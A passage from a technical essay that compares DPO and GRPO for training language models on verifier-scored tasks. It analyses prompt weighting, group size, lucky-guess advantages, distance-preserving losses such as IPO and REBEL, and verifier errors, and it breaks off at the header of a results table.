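The table seems to suggest that GRPO favours prompts of medium difficulty. The opposite is true if the measure is how much each method values an improvement in the success rate, because $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$ also changes with difficulty. The average gradient of a correct answer is $\nabla p/p$ and that of an incorrect one is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, so their difference averages

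$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

This is large compared with $\nabla p$ when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. In a very large group $k/G$ is close to $p$, so $s$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying by each method's weight then gives the quantity whose gradient the method follows:

| Method | Expected direction | Quantity it increases |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random or averaged pairs | $\nabla p/[p(1-p)]$ | $\log[p/(1-p)]$ |
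| GRPO | $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
| Dr. GRPO | $\nabla p$ | $p$ |

Bay and Yearick credit the arcsine result to earlier work. The DPO row follows from the same reasoning and shows that DPO increases the log-odds of a correct answer, at least while the policy equals the reference.

These quantities weight improvements very differently. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 51% under Dr. GRPO, from 50% to about 54% under GRPO, and from 50% to about 67% under DPO.

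Real groups are smaller, which weakens the effect because prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 often give unanimous groups, which produce no update. The next table compares a prompt with a 5% success rate to one with a 50% success rate. Each entry is the ratio of their average multipliers on $\nabla p$, with unanimous groups counted as zero.

| Group size | DPO, random or averaged pairs | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
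|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Very large | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

At ordinary group sizes, the conversion changes each prompt's weight only moderately. The difference grows with the number of samples, because DPO gives a full-weight pair to any prompt with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. An offline pipeline that samples many answers per prompt will therefore give more weight to very hard and very easy prompts than a GRPO run with small groups does.

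### After the first step

If the trainer refreshes the reference and the generating model at every step, the policy always equals the reference, so the comparison above holds throughout training. If the reference stays fixed, the policy soon differs from it.

DPO's sigmoid factor changes as the policy moves. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 10 and the rejected one's has fallen by 10, which is an average change of only 0.025 per token in 400-token answers. $\Delta$ is then 2, and the factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. This cuts the prompt's weight to about a quarter of its initial value, a bigger change than the difference between 1 and 4 correct answers makes in GRPO. Multiplying the loss by $s$ can therefore set the weights at the start of a long offline run, but it can't stop them from changing during training.

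GRPO recomputes each prompt's weight from a new count of correct answers. If the model improves on prompt B from 2 correct answers out of 8 to 4, 7 and then 8, the weight goes from 0.43 to 0.50, 0.33 and then 0. DPO's factor depends on how well the policy separates two stored answers, so it can shrink even if the model solves the problem no more often than before. A stored $k$ doesn't change during training.

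Clipping also limits GRPO's updates, but only when the trainer makes several updates on the same answers. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets the limits at 0.28 above and 0.2 below, so a token in a correct answer gets no further push once its probability is 28% higher than when the model wrote the answer, and a token in an incorrect answer gets none once its probability is 20% lower. These limits apply to single tokens and reset with each new sample, whereas DPO's factor gradually weakens the update for a whole pair, based on the change from the reference model.

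Differences in answer length can make the GRPO and DPO updates differ even at the first step. The original GRPO formula, which Wu and colleagues use, divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If a correct answer has 200 tokens and an incorrect one has 500, each token in the correct answer gets 2.5 times as much weight as each token in the incorrect one. Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities without dividing, so tokens in both answers count equally. Lanchantin and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the division out of GRPO. Dividing DPO's log-probability ratios by length would also bring the two methods closer.

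### Groups of two

With two answers per prompt, a mixed group always has one correct and one incorrect answer, so it allows a single pair and $s$ is always 1/2. All the weights in the first table then agree up to a constant, so converting a mixed group to a preference pair loses nothing at the first step. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO's advantages in this case are +1 for the higher score and −1 for the lower one, as in a pairwise comparison.

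Wu and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO works because it contrasts correct with incorrect answers, as DPO does, and not because a large group gives an accurate estimate of the success rate $p$. If so, two answers per prompt should be enough. They also calculate the average advantage at $G = 2$. A correct answer gets +1 if the other answer is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, and 0 otherwise, so its average is $1-p$. An incorrect answer averages $-p$. These are Dr. GRPO's advantages in a very large group. Going from 16 answers to 2 therefore removes most of GRPO's extra emphasis on very easy and very hard prompts. Wu and colleagues consider it an open question whether that emphasis helps.

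The paper's explanation of why the contrast helps is less convincing. According to the paper, subtracting an incorrect answer's gradient cancels noise shared with the correct answer's gradient, which requires the two to be positively correlated. But the model samples answers to a given prompt independently, so for that prompt there is no shared noise to cancel. Subtracting the group mean helps simply because it makes the coefficients smaller. At $p = 0.5$, scores of 1 and 0 become roughly +0.5 and −0.5. If correct and incorrect gradients are equally noisy, with variance $V$, each answer contributes about $0.25V$ on average instead of $0.5V$.

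Zhou and colleagues measured this benefit on 500 arithmetic questions with three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Subtracting the group mean gave a smaller gradient error than using raw scores at every group size from 4 to 64. With groups of 8 answers, the error was already close to the error from subtracting the true success rate.

The main experiment in *It Takes Two* compared GRPO with 2 and with 16 answers per prompt. Wu and colleagues trained three small models for ten passes over about 7,500 problems from either MATH or the dataset released with DAPO. Each update used 512 answers, from either 256 prompts with 2 answers each or 32 prompts with 16. The two-answer runs therefore had an eighth as many updates, so Wu and colleagues made their learning rate eight times higher. Those runs generated 150,000 answers in total, and the 16-answer runs generated 1.2 million.

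They tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 32 answers per problem. The table gives the plain average of the five accuracies.

| Model and training problems | Untrained | 2 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% |
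| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO problems | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO problems | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% |

Wu and colleagues report that training with two answers per prompt kept 98.1% of the performance of training with sixteen, in 21% of the time. The averages in their table give 97.4% (38.3% accuracy compared with 39.4%). Both the 98.1% and the 97.4% include what the models could do before training. Counting only the improvement, the two-answer runs achieved 94% of the gain with an eighth of the generated answers. That is a very good tradeoff, although sixteen answers did better in four of the five comparisons.

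Using smaller groups should hurt most on hard problems. Wu and colleagues argue that sampling two answers at a time explores as well as sampling sixteen if the total number of answers is the same, but the totals differed in their main experiment. Over ten passes, each problem got 20 attempts in the two-answer runs and 160 in the sixteen-answer runs. If a problem's success rate stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160. In a longer comparison on MATH, the two-answer version replaced groups whose answers all got the same score with new samples. It reached a higher test score than the sixteen-answer version in less time.

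These results matter for DPO because a two-answer GRPO run got nearly all of the improvement while training on at most one pair per prompt at a time. Learning from single pairs is evidently not a serious handicap when the model writes new answers throughout training. The experiment doesn't show that this holds for an offline set, where the pairs never change.

### Where larger groups helped

Several other experiments favour larger groups. Lanchantin and colleagues gained 2.4 points by going from 4 answers per prompt to 8. When Zhang and colleagues went from 16 to 2, GRPO's accuracy fell by almost 6 points. Their smaller groups also meant fewer answers in total, as in Wu and colleagues' *It Takes Two*, but accuracy fell much more, possibly because Wu and colleagues made up for the smaller groups with more prompts per update and a higher learning rate.

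Zhou and colleagues separated group size from the number of answers by fixing the total per update. With $B$ prompts and $G$ answers to each, they show that the error in the gradient has the form

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG^2}$$

The term with $c_1$ comes from differences between prompts, so it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The middle term depends only on the total number of answers, $BG$. The term with $c_3$ comes from estimating the success rate from a small group. For any fixed total, the best group size is $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. This size depends on the model and the problems, so there is no reason to expect one size to be best for every experiment.

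They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 answers per update and group sizes from 4 to 128. Over five runs of each, 32 was the best size at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with each setting:

| Answers per update | $G = 4$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 32$ | $G = 64$ | $G = 128$ |
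|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| 4,096 | 76.9% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

Groups of 64 beat groups of 4 by only 0.9 points on average. The scores also rise and fall irregularly as $G$ grows, as expected from single runs, so they don't establish 64 as the best size. Zhou and colleagues didn't test groups of 2.

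The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues found that group size made little difference when the total number of answers was fixed, and Wu and colleagues lost a little accuracy when they cut that total to one eighth. In another test, without dividing by the standard deviation, Wu and colleagues tried groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 for the same number of passes. All four followed a similar course, and training reward rose with the total number of answers. That total may matter more than how the trainer divides it into groups.

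Bay and Yearick give a different argument for large groups. They calculate that the average value of $s$ takes 11 answers to reach 95% of its large-group value for a prompt with a 50% success rate, but 69 for a prompt with a 5% success rate. With 8 answers, the harder prompt reaches only 54% of that value. This is a reason to use more samples only if the trainer wants GRPO's full emphasis on prompts with very high or very low success rates, since a smaller group reduces that emphasis and brings the weights closer to Dr. GRPO's.

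### Is GRPO's weighting worth keeping?

The main objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. According to Bay and Yearick, the Dr. GRPO paper identified this as a "question-level difficulty bias" and removed the division for that reason.

Bay and Yearick estimated the bias on Big-Math by adding up each method's weights over all problems. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time received 13.9% of the total weight in Dr. GRPO and 24.7% in GRPO. Problems with success rates between 40% and 60% received 22.8% in Dr. GRPO and 17.5% in GRPO. But these figures assume very large groups. In a simulation with 8 answers per prompt, the extreme problems' share rose only from 14.3% in Dr. GRPO to 17.0% in GRPO. The calculation also assumes that $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$ has the same length for every problem,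 which may not hold for a real model. Weighting all mixed groups equally, as DPO does, would give extreme problems an even larger share than GRPO does.

The bias may also be useful, since a rare correct answer to a hard problem is an example of something the model can't yet do reliably. In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. But each simulated problem has its own adjustable probability, so extra weight on one doesn't slow progress on the others, whereas in a language model all problems share the same parameters. GRPO's coefficient is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's for every mixed group, so unless the learning rates compensated for this, some of its lead came from taking larger steps. The extra weight is symmetric, so nearly solved problems get as much of it as hard ones.

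Experiments with language models give little reason to prefer either weighting. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on MATH, using 16 answers per problem and several ways of calculating the advantage. Each score below is an average over eight benchmarks, which differ between the two models. SignBalance is the paper's own method.

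| Method | Prompt weight | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $s$ | 34.24% | 42.80% |
| Dr. GRPO | $s^2$ | 34.23% | 42.51% |
| RLOO | $\frac{16}{15}s^2$ | 34.75% | 43.05% |
| SignBalance | $k/G$ | 36.61% | 43.78% |

RLOO compares each score with the average of the *other* answers' scores. Bay and Yearick prove that this equals subtracting the group mean and multiplying by $G/(G-1)$, which is 16/15 here. RLOO and Dr. GRPO should therefore train almost identically, yet their results differ by about half a point on both models, which gives a rough idea of how much chance and small implementation differences can matter. The differences between GRPO and Dr. GRPO are smaller still, so losing GRPO's exact prompt weights is unlikely to explain a large gap between DPO and GRPO.

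### Rare correct answers that are lucky guesses

Wang and colleagues object instead to the weight a single answer can get. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. The larger weight makes sense if the model found a rare line of reasoning, but it may only have guessed. They call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage".

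Multiple-choice questions are the clearest example of correct answers reached by luck. Suppose the model solves a four-option question by reasoning 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. Its success rate is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 32.5\%$, and fewer than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning. But such questions rarely produce the extreme advantage that comes from having only one correct answer in 16 samples. Random guessing gets 4 of 16 right on average, which gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73, and it gets exactly one right only 5% of the time.

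A single lucky guess in a group is more likely when a problem has a moderate number of plausible answers. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of the MATH training problems have a whole number between −10 and 10 as the answer. A model that guessed uniformly among these 21 numbers would get exactly one correct answer in 37% of groups of 16, and that answer would receive the full advantage of 3.87.

They may overstate how common guessing is in MATH as a whole. They classify 56% of the problems as having a limited set of possible answers, but this includes whole numbers between −100 and 100, where a random guess succeeds only 0.5% of the time. They also say that sampling uniformly from the ten most common answers would score 20.6%. But always answering 2, the most common answer, would score only 2.69%, and choosing at random among the ten can't do better. The 20.6% must be the share of problems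 whose answer is in the top ten, so random choice would score about 2%.

Converting samples to pairs concentrates the update even more on rare correct answers. In averaged all-pairs DPO, the $k$ correct answers in a group share a fixed total weight. A lone correct answer therefore gets 8 times as much weight as each of the 8 correct answers in an evenly split group of 16. The ratio is 3.87 in GRPO and less than 2 in Dr. GRPO. Using a single random pair has the same problem, because a lone correct answer is always the chosen response. Multiplying each pair's loss by $s$ reduces the ratio to 3.87, the same as in GRPO. Wang and colleagues' argument therefore supports correcting DPO's weights more strongly than it supports abandoning GRPO's.

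SignBalance gives every correct answer the same advantage $c$ and every incorrect one $-c\,k/(G-k)$, so that the advantages sum to zero. The advantage of an incorrect answer therefore depends on the number of correct answers, $k$, although Wang and colleagues describe the size of the advantage as independent of it. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the one incorrect answer gets $-15c$. The update for a mixed group is $c\,\frac{k}{G}(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$, so SignBalance too keeps GRPO's direction and changes the prompt weight. A group with 15 correct answers gets 15 times the weight of a group with one, which strongly favours problems the model can already solve.

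On the smaller model, SignBalance's average was 2.4 points above GRPO's, with the largest gains on tests with few possible answers. It scored 71.9% on SAT-Math, compared with GRPO's 65.6%, and 35.4% on AQuA, another multiple-choice test, compared with 29.5%. On MATH-500, where most answers are harder to guess, it scored 53.6%, below GRPO's 56.6%. This pattern fits the guessing explanation, although the SAT-Math gain may be only four questions, since all the scores on that test are multiples of 1/64. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, which tends to favor methods whose results vary a lot. On the larger model, SignBalance led GRPO by 1 point, about twice the unexplained difference between RLOO and Dr. GRPO.

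Weighting cannot separate a correct guess from correct reasoning, because the verifier gives both a score of 1. Lowering the weight of rare correct answers also weakens the signal from hard problems that the model solved by reasoning. Where answers are easy to guess, checking the reasoning or asking for a more specific answer would address the problem more directly, in both DPO and GRPO.

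## What happens to the size of the score difference

A preference pair records which of two answers scored higher, but not by how much. The DPO loss is the same whether the two answers scored 1.0 and 0.0 or 0.51 and 0.50. Even with 0/1 scores, where the difference in a valid pair is always 1, the loss doesn't use that difference, so it sets no limit on how far training should push the two answers' probabilities apart.

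### The gap that the reward objective calls for

DPO starts from an objective, reward minus a KL penalty, that does set a limit. Its best policy is the reference reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so for a correct answer $y_w$ and an incorrect answer $y_l$,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} = r_w - r_l = 1$$

The left side is $\Delta$, so the best policy has $\Delta = 1$ for every such pair. That is already a large change. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which would raise a success rate from 5% to 99.9%, or from 0.01% to 69%.

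When a verifier labels the pairs, the DPO loss keeps falling as the reward difference $\Delta$ between the correct and incorrect answers grows, so it has no minimum at $\Delta = 1$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1 means that the better answer wins 73% of comparisons, because $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the correct answer won a share $q$ of comparisons, the average loss would be lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, so $q = 0.73$ would give $\Delta = 1$. But the correct answer wins every comparison scored by a verifier, so $q = 1$. The loss on a pair is then 0.69 at $\Delta = 0$, 0.31 at 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5.

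Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one answer always wins, DPO's optimal policy gives the losing answer a probability of 0, whatever the value of $\beta$. With human judgements, one answer can appear to always win by chance, since an answer that people prefer 80% of the time may well win its only recorded comparison, but with a verifier one answer always wins in every pair. The paper also says that the separate reward model in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback gives some protection, because in practice it underfits such data and so keeps the rewards finite.

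They demonstrated the effect on a policy that chooses among three actions, trained for 18,000 steps on three comparisons. With DPO, the policy ended up choosing the winning action every time at every regularisation strength they tried.

The best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor, so different correct solutions keep their relative frequencies. DPO training that continues past $\Delta = 1$ on a stored pair favours the correct solution in that pair over other correct solutions. It can also widen the gap between the pair's two answers while making both less probable. The risk comes from these side effects, because making a wrong answer very improbable isn't harmful in itself.

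### What stops the gap in practice

Training ends long before the gap becomes infinite. The sigmoid factor shrinks as $\Delta$ grows, so under plain gradient descent a well-separated pair gains only about 0.7 in $\Delta$ each time the number of steps doubles. Adam reduces this slowdown because it rescales small gradients. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that this rescaling is why increasing Adam's epsilon made their DPO runs more stable.

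Offline trainers usually rely on short runs. Verma and Ravindran made three passes over about 700 pairs with $\beta = 0.1$, which is far fewer steps than the 18,000 on three comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as another standard remedy. Short runs and early stopping both make the final gap depend on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as $\beta$.

With fresh data and a reference that is also refreshed at every step, however, the loss doesn't depend on how far the model has moved since training began. The loss stops changing the model on a prompt when that prompt's groups stop producing pairs, but this doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. Lanchantin and colleagues saw the entropy of the next-token distribution fall sharply in all their semi-online and online runs on mathematics, with both DPO and GRPO.

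GRPO has a finite target if it includes a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, its success rate converges to a fixed point above the reference model's rate. But the target can be very distant. In the GRPO runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, which used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and did not divide by the standard deviation, the best policy would have a log-ratio difference of $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$ between a correct and an incorrect answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference would be 10. Versions of GRPO without a KL term have no finite target. So for 0/1 scores, the lack of a finite target distinguishes DPO more from the objective it starts from than from GRPO as people run it.

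### Scores between 0 and 1

Converting graded scores into preference pairs loses more information. A program that runs unit tests can score each answer by the share of tests the answer passes. Suppose four answers to a programming problem score 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.0.

Best-versus-worst pairs the first answer with the last and drops the other two. All-pairs makes six pairs, since no scores tie. At the first step, when every pair has the same sigmoid factor, each pair adds one unit to its better answer and subtracts one from its worse answer. The top answer wins three comparisons and the next wins two and loses one, so the net weights are +3, +1, −1 and −3. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.6 from each score and divides by the standard deviation of 0.394. The table rescales each method's weights to a standard deviation of 1 so the columns are comparable.

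| Score | Best-versus-worst | All-pairs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.41 | +1.34 | +1.02 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.0 | −1.41 | −1.34 | −1.52 |

In GRPO, the program that passes 90% of the tests gets three quarters as much weight as the perfect one. In all-pairs DPO, it gets a third as much, because only its rank matters. The first updates of the two methods point in the same direction for 0/1 scores but in different directions here, so no prompt weight can make them match.

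GRPO also loses the size of the score differences and keeps only their relative spacing. If the same four scores are squeezed into the range from 0.50 to 0.52, the advantages stay exactly as they are in the table, because the mean and standard deviation change with the scores. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it would keep the scale too, and the top answer's advantage would fall from +0.4 to +0.008. In a group of two, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, so even the relative spacing is lost.

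Discarding distances can also help. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, argue that the scores of learned reward models vary too much in range to give stable advantages, and that rankings are steadier. One of their methods replaces the scores in a group with evenly spaced values from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst, then runs GRPO on those values. In the four-answer example, the values are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are the all-pairs weights, so GRPO on ranks and all-pairs DPO make the same first update, apart from its size.

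For tasks with a verifier, Niu and colleagues also tried keeping the 0/1 score and adding a bounded bonus for rank. This gave the largest and most stable improvements on mathematics and logic. Using ranks alone did slightly worse, which they attribute to the missing verifier score. Even with ranks alone, their algorithm places correct answers above incorrect ones, so the lost information is probably the size of the gap between them, which becomes no larger than the gap between two correct answers. This is weak evidence that the size of the score difference is worth keeping when the score is reliable.

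The reliability of a unit-test score depends on the tests. If one faulty test fails at random, two equally good programs may score 1.0 and 0.9. GRPO gives them similar advantages, but all-pairs conversion makes them a preference pair with the same weight as any other.

### Losses that restore the distance

Several losses put a distance back into pairwise training. They are easiest to compare when written in terms of $\Delta$.

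Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy for the unlimited gap, replaces the logarithm with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The loss is zero at $\Delta = 1/2$ and rises on both sides, so training lowers $\Delta$ when it exceeds 1/2. This target comes from IPO's objective, which is the probability that the policy's answer beats one from the model that generated the data, again minus a KL penalty. If that model has success rate $p$ and a tie counts as half a win, a correct answer wins with probability $1 - p/2$ and an incorrect one with probability $(1-p)/2$. The difference is 1/2 for every $p$. On 0/1 scores, IPO's objective therefore has the same best policy as the ordinary reward objective with $\beta$ doubled, and the fixed target restores the size of the score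 difference, which was lost when the scores were converted into a pair.

A fixed gap suits graded scores less well. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target strengthens the signal from pairs with a small true difference and weakens it for pairs with a large one. In the four-answer example, the six gaps can't all be 1/2. The least-squares compromise spaces the answers evenly, 1/4 apart, which preserves only their ranking.

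A margin keeps DPO's logarithm and shifts it by the score difference, with a constant $\gamma$ that sets the strength:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta - \gamma(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

With a margin based on the score difference, training pushes the two responses in a pair apart more strongly and for longer when their scores differ more. The loss still keeps falling however far apart they get. With 0/1 scores, every pair has the same margin, so the margin delays the point at which the push fades but doesn't distinguish between pairs.

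A soft label does create a finite target. The trainer treats the chosen answer as better with probability $q$ instead of with certainty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad q = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Its minimum is at $\Delta = r_w - r_l$. For a verifier pair, $q$ is 0.73 and the minimum is at $\Delta = 1$, the same as for the reward objective.

The most direct approach is to regress on the score difference itself. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the same closed-form policy as DPO but keep the rewards:

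$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}} = \big(\Delta - (r_i - r_j)\big)^2$$

They use $1/\eta$ where this formula has $\beta$, and the reference inside $\Delta$ is the policy from the previous round. The loss doesn't require one answer to be better than the other. For two correct answers, the target is $\Delta = 0$, which keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as under the reference.

The next table compares the pair scored 1.0 and 0.0 with the pair scored 1.0 and 0.9. The last column gives the ratio of the first update's strength on the wider pair to its strength on the narrower pair, with $\gamma = 1$.

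| Loss | Target for 1.0 and 0.0 | Target for 1.0 and 0.9 | Relative push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | 1 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DPO with margin | none | none | 1.4 |
| DPO with soft label | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| REBEL | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |

REBEL's first update also restores the prompt weight. Each pair contributes $(r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j)$ times a constant, the same expression that Zhou and colleagues derived for GRPO without the division. When averaged over all pairs in a group, including ties, REBEL's first update matches Dr. GRPO's. However, REBEL's limit applies to each round separately, so if every round reached its target exactly, the log-ratio difference relative to the starting model would grow by $1/\beta$ per round.

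None of these targets constrains the probability of answers missing from the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves this for IPO using an example with three possible answers, two of which appear in the pairs. The loss fixes the ratio between those two but not their total probability, so the third can take the rest and the KL divergence from the reference is unbounded. Eight samples cover a tiny fraction of the possible solutions to a problem, so a finite gap does not guarantee that the model stays close to the reference.

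*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss while the rejected answer is still more probable than the chosen one, if the reference favoured it strongly enough. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of more than 5 in log-probability under the reference is enough, and a short wrong answer can easily have that over a long correct one. This objection is less serious here, because the best policy under the reward objective can also leave the wrong answer more probable. Accuracy depends on the total probability of all correct answers, which can be high even when each long one is improbable, since there may be a great many of them.

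### Measurements on tasks with a verifier

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summarisation, chat and image generation. On summarisation, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL outperformed versions trained with DPO and PPO. But the scores came from learned reward models, so the result doesn't show how much using the size of the score difference helps when a program marks answers 0 or 1.

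A related method, A\*-PO, comes closer. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) applies regression to single answers. In the exact solution of the reward objective, an answer's $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals its reward minus a value $V^*$ that depends only on the prompt. For 0/1 scores,

$$V^* = \beta\log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. At $p = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $V^*$ is 0.86, so the target is +0.14 for a correct answer and −0.86 for an incorrect one. The difference is 1, as before, but now each answer has its own target, which a pair can't provide. The paper reports competitive or better results on reasoning benchmarks and a smaller KL divergence from the base model. A\*-PO also drops clipping and needs only one new answer per prompt during training, so this comparison doesn't isolate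 the effect of the score distance.

Verma and Ravindran changed only the loss. They built a set of pairs using a model already trained for 300 steps with GRPO, then trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those pairs with either DPO or IPO.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1% | 90.9% |
| DPO | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| IPO | 53.2% | 80.6% |

They conclude that the standard DPO loss suits pairs from binary rewards better than IPO does. The 6-point gap on MATH-500 is larger than the variation between seeds in their other runs, so it is probably real for this configuration. But they report no spread for IPO and no settings chosen for it, and the $\beta$ of 0.1 they give for DPO could have a quite different effect in IPO.

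They trained with Hugging Face's TRL library. According to one version of the *TRL documentation*, the IPO loss averages log-likelihoods over an answer's tokens, whereas DPO adds them up. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target for the log-ratio difference is $1/(2 \times 0.1) = 5$. If that is a total, two 400-token answers reach it after very small changes per token, well before DPO's gradient fades. If it is an average per token, the total is 2,000. DPO's sigmoid factor falls to 0.12 at a total of 20, so the averaged version of IPO would keep widening the gap towards a target 100 times as far away, and would hardly limit it, although IPO was designed to do so.

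Verma and Ravindran don't state which version they used, but the GSM8K result suggests too much training rather than too little. A run that stopped early should have stayed near the untrained model's 90.9%, as all their DPO and GRPO runs did, but this one lost 10 points. A fair test would try several values of $\beta$ for each loss, repeat the runs with different seeds, and record the gap each model reached.

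### When the verifier is wrong

An unlimited gap does the most damage when the label is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching final answers is brittle. A correct answer in an unexpected form can become the rejected answer in a pair. Verma and Ravindran report that this happened to some of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's unreadable outputs, and they think it explains why Llama needed a longer GRPO warm-up than Qwen before its pairs became useful.

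These errors concentrate on easy prompts. Suppose the verifier wrongly fails a share $e$ of correct answers and never passes an incorrect one. If $p$ is the true success rate, the share of rejected answers that are really correct is

$$\frac{pe}{1 - p + pe}$$

If a verifier marks 10% of correct answers wrong ($e = 0.1$) and never accepts a wrong answer, both answers are correct in 2% of pairs when the model solves the prompt 20% of the time ($p = 0.2$), in 9% at $p = 0.5$ and in 47% at $p = 0.9$. On a prompt that the model always solves, 57% of groups of 8 samples would contain both passing and failing scores, and every pair from those groups would prefer one correct answer over another.

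GRPO trains on the same wrong scores, but it draws new samples each time it returns to a prompt, so a random parsing failure affects only one visit. An offline pair repeats the error in every pass over the data. DPO's sigmoid factor makes this worse, because a pair that contradicts what the model has learned elsewhere keeps a large weight. A squared loss doesn't solve this, since its gradient also grows with the distance from the target.

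Consistent formatting errors affect both methods, and resampling doesn't remove them. The two methods can also have different error rates in the same study. Verma and Ravindran limited GRPO's answers to 384 tokens, and about 52% of the Llama outputs without a marked final answer had been cut off mid-reasoning. The answers for their DPO pairs could be up to 896 tokens long.

A standard pair doesn't record any of this doubt for the loss to use. The DPO loss in PyTorch has a label smoothing setting that represents uncertainty about the labels, but its default is 0. Setting it to 0.1 puts the minimum at $\Delta = 2.2$ instead of infinity, and 0.27 puts it at 1, the same point as the soft label for a verifier pair. A single value for the whole dataset still applies the same uncertainty to a readable wrong number and a cut-off solution. If the trainer saves the reason for each score of 0 with the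 answer, it can leave unreadable answers out of the pairs or give them a softer label.

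## Measured gaps between DPO and GRPO

Published comparisons on tasks with a verifier disagree about whether DPO or GRPO is better. The results range from a lead of about 11 points for DPO to a lead of 4 points for GRPO, and none of the experiments changed only the loss. The runs also differed in some of the following:

- the age of the answers
- the number of answers per prompt, and how many of them entered the loss
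- the rule for choosing pairs
- the treatment of unanimous groups
- the length limit on answers
- the KL penalty and the reference model
- the learning rate and the total compute

A gap in final accuracy measures how much accuracy is lost by converting scores to pairs only if everything else on this list was the same or made no difference.

### Online DPO and GRPO on NuminaMath

Lanchantin and colleagues come closest to such a test for mathematics with 0/1 scores. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, using the same verifier, batch size, learning rate and length limit for every method. DPO used one random pair per prompt, while GRPO used all 8 answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, on 1,980 held-out NuminaMath problems and on AMC23, a much smaller set of competition problems, with the reported standard errors in brackets.

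| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
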